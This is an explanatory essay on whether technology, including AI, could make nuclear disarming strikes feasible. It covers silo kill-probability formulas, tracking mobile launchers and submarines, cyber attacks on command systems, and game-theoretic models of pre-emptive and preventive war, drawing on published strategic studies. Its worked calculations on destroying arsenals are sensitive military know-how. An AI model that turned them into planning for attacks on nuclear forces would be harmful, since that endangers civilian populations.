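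Lieber tested the effect of technology more directly, looking at railways, rapid-firing guns and artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons. The standard view is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. He found that railways and tanks did not reliably help attackers, and that leaders seldom based decisions about war on their beliefs about the balance between attack and defence. Glaser and Kaufmann think such critics exaggerate how hard this balance is to measure. They propose estimating what each side could achieve if it used its forces well, much as military planners already do.

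But a large part of the problem is whether a state uses its forces well. Stephen Biddle, who studies how armies fight, argues that their methods often matter more than their equipment. Anyone judging by technology alone would have predicted the wrong result in two battles of the world wars. In March 1918 German infantry broke through British trenches on the Western Front, where attacks had failed for three years, mainly by using surprise, short bombardments and small groups that moved from cover to cover. In July 1944 the British attacked in Normandy with masses of tanks and control of the air, and a deep German defence stopped them.

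Biddle's objection is weaker for nuclear weapons, because no way of organising infantry will protect a city from a warhead, whereas skilful troops can overcome a machine gun. It is strongest for new conventional weapons such as drones, where armies are still learning what works. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early analyses suggested that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but later studies cast doubt on this. Jervis, writing five years after the war, declined to give a firm judgement.

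Governments cannot always wait that long, so they act on what they believe at the time. Before 1914, most expected attackers to win quickly. After the slaughter of the First World War, France and Britain expected defenders to hold, but in May 1940 the German army broke through in the Ardennes, and France surrendered six weeks later.

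## Technologies that could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

A disarming strike is meant to eliminate an opponent's second-strike capability by destroying its nuclear weapons or cutting them off from whoever orders their use. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technological advances are making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. They think this also helps explain why nuclear-armed states kept competing for arms and allies when their arsenals seemed secure, since an arsenal that is safe today may not stay safe.

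### How arsenals survive

Governments protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them, moving them, and building more than an enemy can destroy. A hardened silo is a reinforced underground shaft that can withstand all but a very close nuclear explosion. Submarines hide in the ocean, while lorries carry missiles between shelters, tunnels and woods. If a country has several types of weapon, one new sensor will not expose them all. The United States relies on silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also have missiles on lorries, and Britain has only submarines.

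It is difficult to get all of these protections at once. A silo is hard to conceal during construction and can't be moved once an enemy finds it. A missile carried on a lorry can move, but it is easy to destroy if found. Lieber and Press add that if an enemy secretly learned to track a country's submarines, that country could lose its second-strike capability almost overnight without knowing it.

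A country can also fire its missiles before incoming warheads arrive, so that the attacker hits empty silos. Partly for this reason, Leitenberg (2026) treats counterforce capability as dependent on both sides' forces and changing with them. For many years, an attacker may be able to destroy missiles that stand in the open, then lose that ability when their owner moves them into silos.

### Missile accuracy against silos

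To destroy a silo, a warhead has to explode within a certain distance of it, the lethal radius *L*. Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aiming point in which half its warheads would land. If the missile works properly with probability *R*, the usual estimate of its chance of destroying the silo is

*R* × (1 − 0.5<sup>(*L*/CEP)²</sup>)

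Lieber and Press used standard formulas to compare how well American missiles in 1985 and 2017 could destroy a silo that can withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. Over that period, better guidance reportedly cut the CEP of the land-based Minuteman III from 183 to 120 metres. They estimated that the missile's chance of destroying the silo was about 54% in 1985 and just over 74% in 2017. The formula above gives the same results with a reliability of 80% and a lethal radius of about 233 metres.

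Submarine-launched missiles improved much more, from 9% to 80%. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief based on the article, puts the later figure at about 90%, perhaps because it assumes more reliable missiles. In 1985 these missiles were useful mainly against cities and other soft targets. They can now threaten silos too, often from close range and from directions the defender doesn't expect.

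Accuracy also makes it easier to fire several warheads at one silo. Previously, attackers had to worry about "fratricide", one warhead destroying or deflecting another. Warheads had to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to avoid each other's blast. But six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud forms that can destroy later warheads and takes about 20 minutes to settle. If the first warhead missed, its dust would shield the silo from a third or fourth. Accurate warheads seldom miss, and a missile that breaks down on the way usually creates no dust over the target to block the others.

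In Lieber and Press's model, a 1985 attack with two Minuteman warheads per silo would leave 42 of 200 silos intact. A 2017 attack with submarine-launched Trident missiles that work 90% of the time would leave none if it used three warheads per silo, or if it used two and quickly reassigned the targets of failed missiles to others. The smaller and more numerous Trident warheads would leave only one silo intact if they had a newer fuse, which compensates for errors in a warhead's path by changing the height at which it explodes.

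"None" here is an average rounded to the nearest whole silo. If three warheads are aimed at each silo, and each independently has a 90% chance of destroying it, an average of one silo in a thousand would survive. With 200 silos, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. The model also assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. Lieber and Press present the results as evidence of a trend, and don't claim to predict how a real attack would go.

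### Nuclear strikes with little fallout

A leader may hold back from a disarming strike because it would kill millions of civilians, even if retaliation seemed unlikely. Many of those deaths would come from fallout, the radioactive debris that spreads when a weapon explodes near the ground. Exploding the weapon higher up largely avoids fallout but normally can't destroy a silo.

Very small, very accurate weapons might destroy silos without causing serious fallout. Lieber and Press calculated that a weapon can destroy a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, while detonating high enough to avoid serious fallout, only if its yield is 0.35 kilotons or less. The Trident's larger warhead has a yield of 455 kilotons. For 0.3-kiloton weapons to work, half of them would have to land within 10 to 15 metres of the target. Lieber and Press thought the B61-12, a guided bomb carried by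 American aircraft, was probably capable of this accuracy.

They then used Defense Department software to simulate attacks on five hardened sites at made-up locations around the edge of North Korea. In the simulations, ten large warheads exploding at ground level killed millions of people across the Korean peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs killed about as many people as a conventional operation might, provided the sites were outside cities.

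The simulation shows that a nuclear disarming strike need not kill millions, but aircraft would have to deliver the bombs, which takes longer than a missile attack and gives more warning. In the simulation, each site also had just over a 95% chance of being destroyed. If those chances were independent, the chance of destroying all five sites would be only about 77%.

### Tracking mobile launchers

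During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press used a digital map of North Korea's roads to estimate how well a modern search would work. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, and newer signal processing lets them detect moving vehicles too. If the United States and its allies pooled their satellites, one could pass within view of the country as often as every 24 minutes. Four drones flying outside North Korean airspace could watch 54% of the roads. Adding four stealthy drones inside it, each able to reach a suspicious vehicle within five minutes, would raise coverage to 97%.

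The length of the gaps matters because a launcher can move between sightings. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 24 kilometres of its last known position after 24 minutes. If a warhead destroyed any launcher within 5 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 23 warheads to cover the whole circle. If the last sighting came five minutes before the explosion, one warhead would be enough. These numbers are illustrative, and launchers that stay on roads would be easier to hit. To strike that soon after a sighting, the attacker would need weapons close by or a way to redirect them in flight, because a missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive.

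AI could help most by sorting through the data. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so plenty of pictures are available to train software to recognise them. Such software might greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bombard.

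The defender has cheap ways to make the search harder. Lalwani, citing work by the physicist Thomas MacDonald, mentioned putting nets over roads and building decoy launchers. Crews can also move at night, under cloud or between satellite passes, and in a war their government might shoot at the satellites. North Korea is unusually easy to search because it is small and the United States can fly drones close to much of it. Russia is about 140 times as large, although its launchers do not operate across all of it.

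### Finding submarines

The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines for long periods of the Cold War, though people often treat such submarines as impossible to find. Seabed microphones detected them, and American submarines then followed them. At times the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. The Soviets learned of the problem in the late 1960s and took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures, which included keeping submarines in protected waters near the Soviet coast.

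Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Modern American submarines are very quiet and have direct access to two oceans. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either detecting the other.

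An AI system might detect a submarine by combining faint signs that people would overlook, such as sounds, small magnetic disturbances, and wakes visible to satellite radar. Underwater drones could fill some of the gaps in sensor coverage. But Winter-Levy doubts that this would expose submarines throughout the oceans. Most underwater drones have limited endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances, and covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. A navy can also play recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites a recent analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond.

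There is no public evidence that any country can now track all of a major rival's missile submarines at sea, though a navy that could do so would have good reason to keep it secret. The danger differs by country. In 2017 Lieber and Press reported that experts thought China was decades away from having submarines quiet enough to survive. The danger also depends on how many submarines are at sea, because one in port is as easy to find as a silo.

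### Attacks on command systems

An attacker might try to stop a rival's order to fire its nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. The American system for detecting attacks and sending orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) argues that threats to such systems are growing around the world. Winter-Levy thinks cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to make a large difference here, but also the hardest to assess.

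A cyber attack on these systems would not destroy any missiles and might only delay retaliation, though the delay could help an attacker who needed another hour to find mobile launchers. Governments also prepare for losing contact with their forces. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed.

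The attacker would also have to build the malware without testing it on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a war. The attacker could test it on a copy, but the copy would only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real network.

### Conventional weapons and Ukraine's drone attack

An attacker could strike a nuclear arsenal using only conventional weapons. Lieber and Press (2016) argued in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that conventional weapons leave too little room for error. America's largest bunker-busting bomb explodes with the force of three to five tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for its smallest nuclear weapon. A conventional weapon has to hit a silo directly, so bad weather or jamming is more likely to make it miss. Some later calculations, however, put the chance that an accurate conventional cruise missile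 would disable a silo well above 90%. But most cruise missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner and could take hours to reach silos far inland, giving the defender time to respond.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 showed that small drones can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft. The Ukrainian security service hid the drones in wooden cabins on lorries. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials reportedly estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. The targets included nuclear-capable bombers that Russia had been using to launch conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

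The attack got around air defences by launching drones close to their targets, but the bombers were parked in the open at known airfields. Drones of that size could do little to a closed silo or a submarine at sea. Most of Russia's nuclear forces were unaffected, and Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that bombers on the ground are vulnerable than that Russia could be disarmed.

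### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a country has 300 missiles, all in known places, and an attacker fires two warheads at each. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target and the two succeed or fail independently, a missile has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of surviving. On average, 12 missiles survive. The chance that none survives is 0.96<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 in a million.

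To have a 50% chance of destroying all 300 missiles, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.8% against each one. At 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all would be 74%, and an average of 0.3 missiles would survive.

Missile defence could stop some of the surviving missiles. The table assumes that each missile carries one warhead and that the defence is equally likely to stop each one.

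| Chance of destroying each missile | Share of survivors the defence stops | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | None | 12 | 5 in a million |
| 96% | 50% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 96% | 90% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 99.9% | None | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.03 | 97% |

A weak missile defence can help a great deal after a first strike. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, gives each of the 44 existing American interceptors a 55% chance of success. At that rate, firing all of them at 12 single-warhead missiles without decoys would stop every missile about half the time. But if each missile carried four warheads, the 44 interceptors would face 48 warheads. Even a defence that stopped 90% of warheads would then have less than a 2% chance of stopping them all.

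The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely. If the attacker has the wrong location for 5% of the missiles, those 15 missiles will survive no matter how many warheads it fires at the wrong places. A fault in guidance software could affect every attacking missile.

Shared causes of failure can also make complete success more likely. In an extreme case, the whole plan works 96% of the time and fails completely the other 4%, leaving all 300 missiles. On average 12 missiles still survive, but the chance that none survives rises from 5 in a million to 96%. So the tiny probability in the first calculation doesn't prove that a disarming strike is hopeless. But the attacker would have to know whether the chance of a shared failure was 4% or 40%, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out without attacking.

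Estimates for real arsenals vary just as widely. In 2006 Lieber and Press modelled an American first strike on Russia, which suggested that it could destroy the entire Russian arsenal. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimates that between about 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive. Different assumptions about how much warning Russia would have, and how many of its launchers and submarines would have left their bases, can easily produce differences of this size.

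### The case that AI could make disarming strikes feasible

Most of the calculations so far concern existing technology, but some writers think advanced AI could overcome the remaining obstacles. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) discusses a scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.) Aschenbrenner argues that "superintelligent" AI could use sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also worry that a state with far better AI might no longer be deterred by other countries' nuclear weapons.

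Pimpale gives a more detailed version, set in the mid-2030s, which doesn't require superintelligence. AI would do much of the design work and lower the cost of satellites, sensors and interceptors. The United States or China would then attack without warning in peacetime, when most of the victim's weapons are at known silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the victim's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while its leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Missile defences would intercept any surviving missiles the victim launched.

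This plan avoids the hardest part of the search, since the attacker has to find a few submarines instead of hundreds of dispersed launchers. But it depends heavily on missile defence, including about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for Golden Dome implies about $92 million per satellite, so 100,000 would cost over $9 trillion. Pimpale expects AI to reduce costs by orders of magnitude, and the plan is unaffordable without that reduction.

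### The replies

Critics of these scenarios accept that AI could improve sensors and weapons. But they doubt that an attacker could find every weapon before the defender adapted, that a leader could trust an untested plan, and that stopping missiles would be enough. People also disagree about how much retaliation a leader would accept.

Fearon sets out many of the objections in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that defenders have many countermeasures and don't need AI as good as the attacker's to use them. They can add decoys, isolate command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and choose routes at random, which no AI could predict. He also passes on a suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where foreign navies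 can't follow.

RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon describes it, Geist argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, meaning that even an extremely powerful computer could not do it in a useful time. Winter-Levy is unsure he would go that far. Intractability results often concern the hardest cases or exact answers, and a good approximation might be enough for an attacker. Geist's argument is more convincing where the defender is also using AI to deceive, because a computer can't recover information that the sensors never collected, and decoys can make the data they do collect misleading.

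A leader might be unable to trust even a plan that would work. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly at about the same time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse against the real target. Fearon doesn't see how AI could estimate the chance of success reliably. A simulation might put it at 99%, but that figure would depend on assumptions about the defender's hidden weapons and secret procedures. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. This objection is probably strongest against a planned attack in peacetime, when the leader can choose to do nothing.

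Missile defence doesn't stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. A country that could no longer rely on missiles might smuggle nuclear devices into a rival's cities or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon questions whether a government that can't stop drug smuggling could stop small nuclear devices. Better surveillance might detect many of them, but an attacker would have to be confident that it had found nearly all. These alternatives work best if the threatened country prepares them in advance, but hiding bombs in foreign cities would create serious dangers.

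Views differ most on how much it matters if a few weapons survive a first strike. On the traditional view of deterrence, destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons achieves little, because the other 10% could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which Winter-Levy says has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. Both views can be right, depending on what the leader expects to happen without a strike. Five nuclear explosions are terrible compared with peace, but a leader who believes that 300 missiles are about to be launched anyway may think a strike that leaves five is worth attempting. For this reason, Fearon thinks fear in an intense crisis is more dangerous than a planned attack.

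Nearly all of these replies depend on how fast AI improves, because countermeasures take time. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could develop the means for a disarming strike in two to five years, and could respond to the defender's countermeasures faster than the defender could invent them. Winter-Levy thinks armed forces would still need time to test and adopt new technology, but he accepts that very rapid progress could leave a rival vulnerable for a period. Much would depend on whether the rival noticed, since it could see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and begin to respond, but might see nothing if the attacker had only become better at analysing data it already collected.

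## Striking first in a crisis for fear of being struck

A leader who would never start a war in peacetime may still order a strike if they think the enemy is about to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958; later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1980 edition). He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

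### The threshold for striking

Suppose that a country loses nothing if peace holds, 50 if it strikes first, and 100 if it is struck first. If the leader waits and the enemy attacks with probability *p*, the expected loss is 100*p*. Striking first means a certain loss of 50, so it has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 50%. In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first.

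| | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Technology makes a first strike more effective | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| The country's forces can survive an attack | 50 | 55 | 91% |

Better sensors or missile defences could create the situation in the second row, because fewer enemy weapons would survive to hit back. In the third row, the country loses little by letting the enemy strike first.

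The threshold depends only on the ratio between a country's losses if it strikes first and its losses if it is struck first. A technology that halved both would leave the threshold at 50%, although the war would be half as destructive. The enemy's forces affect this ratio. If they become harder to destroy, the country's losses from striking first might be 95 instead of 50, and its threshold would rise to 95%.

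### How one side's fear affects the other

Schelling asked whether each side's suspicion could add to the other's until both attacked. In his first model, each side has some chance of attacking even when it shouldn't, because of irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war. Both sides know both chances. With the payoffs in his main example, the threshold is again 50%.

If each side has a 20% chance of attacking in this way, neither chooses to attack. Each can see that 20% is too low to make the other strike in self-defence, so neither has reason to expect a greater risk. But if one side's chance rises above 50%, the other has reason to strike, and the first side, expecting this, strikes too. Fear of the other side's fear therefore either adds no risk or leads both sides to attack.

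In this model, a country can endanger itself by acquiring new weapons. Suppose A and B each have a 30% chance of attacking when they shouldn't, and both have a threshold of 50%. A then acquires sensors that cut its threshold to 20%. A now has a reason to strike, even though B is no more aggressive than before. B can work this out, so it has a reason to strike as well.

Schelling concluded that a country may gain by limiting its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two business partners who don't trust each other and put separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

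Real leaders don't know each other's chances of attacking, and frightened people may not calculate at all. Schelling found that fear can multiply if each side becomes gradually more likely to attack as the other does. For example, suppose each side has a 5% chance of attacking anyway, plus half the chance it sees of the other attacking. Both chances settle at 10%. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 50%. He thought something similar could happen in a government that decides by vote, since more members would favour attacking as the danger grew. It could also happen if a frightened government began to accept weaker evidence that an attack was under way.

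### The option to wait

The threshold applies to a choice between striking now and never striking, but a leader can usually wait and decide again tomorrow. Suppose the enemy has a 60% chance of attacking within a month, including a 3% chance of attacking today. Under the rule, the leader should strike, because 60% is above the threshold of 50%.

Now suppose the leader will know by tomorrow what the enemy intends. Waiting until then brings a 3% chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 3. There is a 57% chance that the leader will learn of a coming attack and strike first, which adds 28.5. In the remaining 40% of cases neither side attacks, and nothing is lost. The total expected loss is 31.5, well below that of striking today. Waiting could be better even if the new information were far from perfect.

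The threshold also treats the chance of attack as fixed, although a leader can reduce it by pulling forces back, explaining what they are doing, or offering a concession. In the bargaining model, some settlement is better for both sides than war unless the first-strike advantage is large. Suppose attacking first raises either side's chance of winning by *f*. Each side then demands *f* more to stay at peace, so the bargaining range shrinks from *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> to

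*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> − 2*f*

If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, a first-strike advantage of five percentage points halves the range of acceptable deals, and one of ten points closes it. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a set of course notes, says that first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to close the range. But smaller advantages still leave fewer acceptable deals, so other problems can more easily cause a war.

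### "Use it or lose it"

A government faces "use it or lose it" pressure when it believes the enemy will destroy its weapons unless it fires them soon. This removes much of the benefit of waiting. If the leader in the example expects to lose the country's missiles overnight, learning the enemy's plans tomorrow won't help. Waiting then means a 60% chance of losing 100, which is worse on average than the certain loss of 50.

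The pressure to strike first is probably greatest on countries with small arsenals. In a war with the United States, for example, North Korea might see American aircraft destroying its launchers one by one. But the prospect of losing a missile is not by itself a good reason to fire it, because a nuclear attack would invite retaliation far worse than losing the missile, and the missiles not yet fired may be all that deters the enemy from going further. Firing makes more sense to a leader who expects the regime to fall anyway, or who hopes that a limited strike will frighten the enemy into stopping.

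A government that wrongly believes its nuclear forces are vulnerable, for example because it thinks an enemy can track its submarines, will feel the same pressure to use them as if it were right. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that automation in conventional forces is more likely to make a country seem better able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons than to actually improve that ability. If a government thinks its enemy believes a disarming strike would work, it may also expect the enemy to try one, even if it is confident the strike would fail.

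Better information could in principle remove B's fear if it is unfounded, whereas fixing a real vulnerability requires new forces or procedures. But to reassure B, A would have to show what its sensors can't do, which would help B hide its weapons. B might also suspect that A was concealing its best sensors.

### Entanglement

A conventional attack can create the same fear if it damages something that nuclear forces also rely on. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, examined this danger in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). Nuclear and conventional forces are "entangled" when they share equipment, or when non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear forces and their command systems. *Entanglement*, a Carnegie volume with Russian and Chinese contributors, also applies the term to missiles that can carry either type of warhead and to nuclear forces based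 alongside conventional ones.

Acton's policy brief *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018) argues that technology is making the problem worse. Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles can reach more of the nuclear command system. Digital equipment gives hackers more to attack, and budget cuts have left the United States with fewer backups. American early-warning satellites now also help defend against conventional missiles, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them in a conventional war.

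In one of Acton's examples, American defences are shooting down Russia's conventional missiles during a war in Europe. Russia attacks American early-warning satellites so that more of its missiles will get through. But the same satellites would detect a nuclear attack on the United States and help American interceptors stop it, so Washington might conclude that Russia was preparing a limited nuclear strike on American territory.

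How much an attack on the satellites should alarm American officials depends on how likely Russia would be to attack them for purely conventional reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials start with a 5% estimate that Russia is preparing a nuclear strike, and think that if it is, there is a 90% chance it will attack the satellites first. If they also think there is a 30% chance of such an attack in a purely conventional war, seeing one should raise their estimate to about 14%. If they put that chance at only 2%, their estimate should rise to about 70%. Officials who don't realise that Russia has a conventional reason to attack could therefore conclude that it is probably preparing a nuclear strike, even if they reason correctly from their assumptions.

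Even if American leaders understood Russia's purpose, they might still feel pressure to act. The American policy of damage limitation relies on satellites and other sensors to find enemy missiles and guide interceptors. Acton warns that losing these sensors could close a "damage-limitation window", so American leaders might want to act before it closed.

China's air-defence radars help protect both its nuclear and its conventional forces. If the United States bombed the radars to protect its own aircraft, China might fear an attack on its nuclear weapons and move its mobile missiles out of their bases. The United States might then mistake this precaution for preparation for an attack.

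Acton thinks nuclear threats or further conventional attacks are more likely responses than immediate nuclear use. These threats or attacks could still widen the war, for instance if the United States bombed anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia.

Two recent attacks suggest that governments do not automatically treat a strike on or near their nuclear infrastructure as the start of a nuclear attack. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A year later, Indian missiles hit Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire later the same day. Neither case was a severe test, because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up its attack and the fighting between India and Pakistan lasted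 only four days.

### Why pre-emptive wars are rare

Fear of attack seems to have rarely led governments to strike first. According to Betts's *Striking First* (2003), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three such pre-emptive wars for *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995): the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the 1967 Arab-Israeli war.

Preventive wars seem to be much more common. The working paper *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 29% of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the definitions. If Reiter's count is roughly right, most of those wars, about 23 in all, must have been preventive.

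Betts argues that pre-emption is rare mainly because leaders are seldom sure enough to strike. They usually cannot tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or taking precautions out of fear.

Leaders may decide not to strike first even when they are nearly certain that an attack is coming. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders believed that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused her chief of staff's request for a pre-emptive air strike, largely because she feared losing American support if Israel appeared to have started the war. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. A comparison of military losses alone leaves out the political harm of striking first.

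Reiter's count may still understate the danger, because it includes only cases that ended in war. A better test would measure how often leaders struck when they expected an attack and saw a large advantage in moving first. If there had been only six such crises, three wars would be an alarmingly high rate. Governments that fear pre-emption also take precautions, such as spending heavily to protect their forces, which may prevent wars that would otherwise have appeared in the count.

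Wars of this kind are also hard to classify. Fear of being struck may contribute to a war that historians attribute mainly to something else, and almost every attacker claims to be defending itself. Even the three accepted cases are debatable. China feared that American troops approaching its border would cross it, but Betts considers that fear almost certainly mistaken, and China's intervention could also count as preventive. Historians disagree about whether Egypt intended to attack in 1967, and about how much the fear of acting too late mattered in 1914.

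No state has ever launched a pre-emptive nuclear attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and kept its bombers on high alert. Some of President Kennedy's military advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade. This suggests that a nuclear advantage and a severe crisis are not enough to cause a strike.

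But luck may be part of the explanation, as it may be for the wider record since 1945. If ten such crises each had a 10% chance of nuclear pre-emption, there would still be about a 35% chance that none led to it. Schelling similarly pointed out that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

The record also comes largely from a period when both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack. Horowitz and colleagues say that the threat of mutual destruction eventually led both to give pre-emption a smaller role in their war plans. Striking first would have been almost as bad as being struck. The record is therefore less reassuring about a future in which new technology makes those forces vulnerable.

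### Fear as a reason for caution

The danger of losing control in a crisis may also discourage governments from starting one. Schelling argued that the Soviet Union might avoid aggression even if it didn't expect the United States to choose nuclear war in response, because a confrontation could still lead to war through panic, misunderstanding or accident. This threat is believable because nobody has to decide to carry it out.

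More dangerous technology could thus lead to fewer crises, but whether it would also lead to fewer wars depends on how strongly governments react. If there were ten crises a century, each with a 1% chance of nuclear war, the expected number of wars per century would be 0.1. If new weapons raised the chance to 3% but fear halved the number of crises, the expected number would rise to 0.15. In this example, the number of crises would have to fall by more than two-thirds for the technology to reduce the risk.

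Some governments might even exploit the danger. Schelling compared this to rocking a boat until the other passenger agrees to row. A threat to drown both people is hard to believe, but rocking the boat creates a real chance that both will drown. The losing side in a limited war has the most reason to try this, since it can't get what it wants by ordinary fighting.

To be cautious, leaders also need to know which actions are dangerous. A commander who doesn't know that a satellite also serves the enemy's nuclear forces has no special reason to hesitate before destroying it. Acton found that no part of the Pentagon tended to have clear responsibility for managing unintended escalation, and that since the Cold War analysts had paid little attention to the risk from Chinese or Russian attacks on American command systems.

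## Attacking early because power is shifting

A preventive attack can arise from a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise how it will behave later. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whereas in the standard account it attacks because it expects the rival to attack it one day. When the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991, the worry on Fearon's reading was that an Iraq with control of much of the Gulf's oil could drive a hard bargain with a country that depended on imports, though nobody expected Iraq to invade America.

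Two states may understand each other perfectly, want to avoid war, and still fail to agree. Before 1914, Russia might have gained by promising to leave Austria alone in the Balkans, if the promise had removed a reason to attack Russia early. Fearon thinks the promise wasn't worth making because it so obviously couldn't be enforced. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more assertive Russian policy, so Russia would have pursued one, even with no wish to conquer Austria.

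### Why the pace of a shift matters

Suppose two states divide a prize that yields 1 in each period, such as the revenue from an oilfield. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that they value the next period's yield at nine-tenths of this period's. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. A war gives the winner the entire stream and costs each side 1. The declining side would win today with probability 0.7, so fighting now is worth

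0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

The rising side makes the offers and never gives more than it must to avoid a war. If the declining side's chance of winning drops to 0.4 in the next period and stays there, war will then be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. From then on, the rising side will concede a stream worth 3 and no more. The most it can do today is give up the whole of today's yield, so the best peaceful offer is worth

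1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7

This is less than 6, and the declining side attacks.

If the same drop takes ten periods, at 0.03 each, the declining side would still win with probability 0.67 in the next period, and war would then be worth 5.7 to it. The best offer today is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.7 = 6.13, which is more than it would get by attacking now, so it has no reason to attack.

| | War now | War next period | Best peaceful offer | Result |
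|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop of 0.3 in one period | 6 | 3 | 3.7 | Attack |
| Drop of 0.03 in each of ten periods | 6 | 5.7 | 6.13 | Peace |

In the slow case, the rising side can keep the peace by giving the declining side 0.87 of the first period's yield. That share then shrinks a little each period and settles at 0.3 when the shift is over. The declining side would never do better by fighting.

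The two cases differ in how much the rising side can give the declining side before the shift is complete. Ten periods' income from the prize can make up for losing half the value of going to war, but one period's income can't. With these numbers, the declining side attacks if its chance of winning is going to drop by more than about 4.4 percentage points in the first period, so a steady drop of 30 points must take at least seven periods to avoid an attack. Faster diplomacy would help little, because negotiators can't hand over income that the prize has not yet produced.

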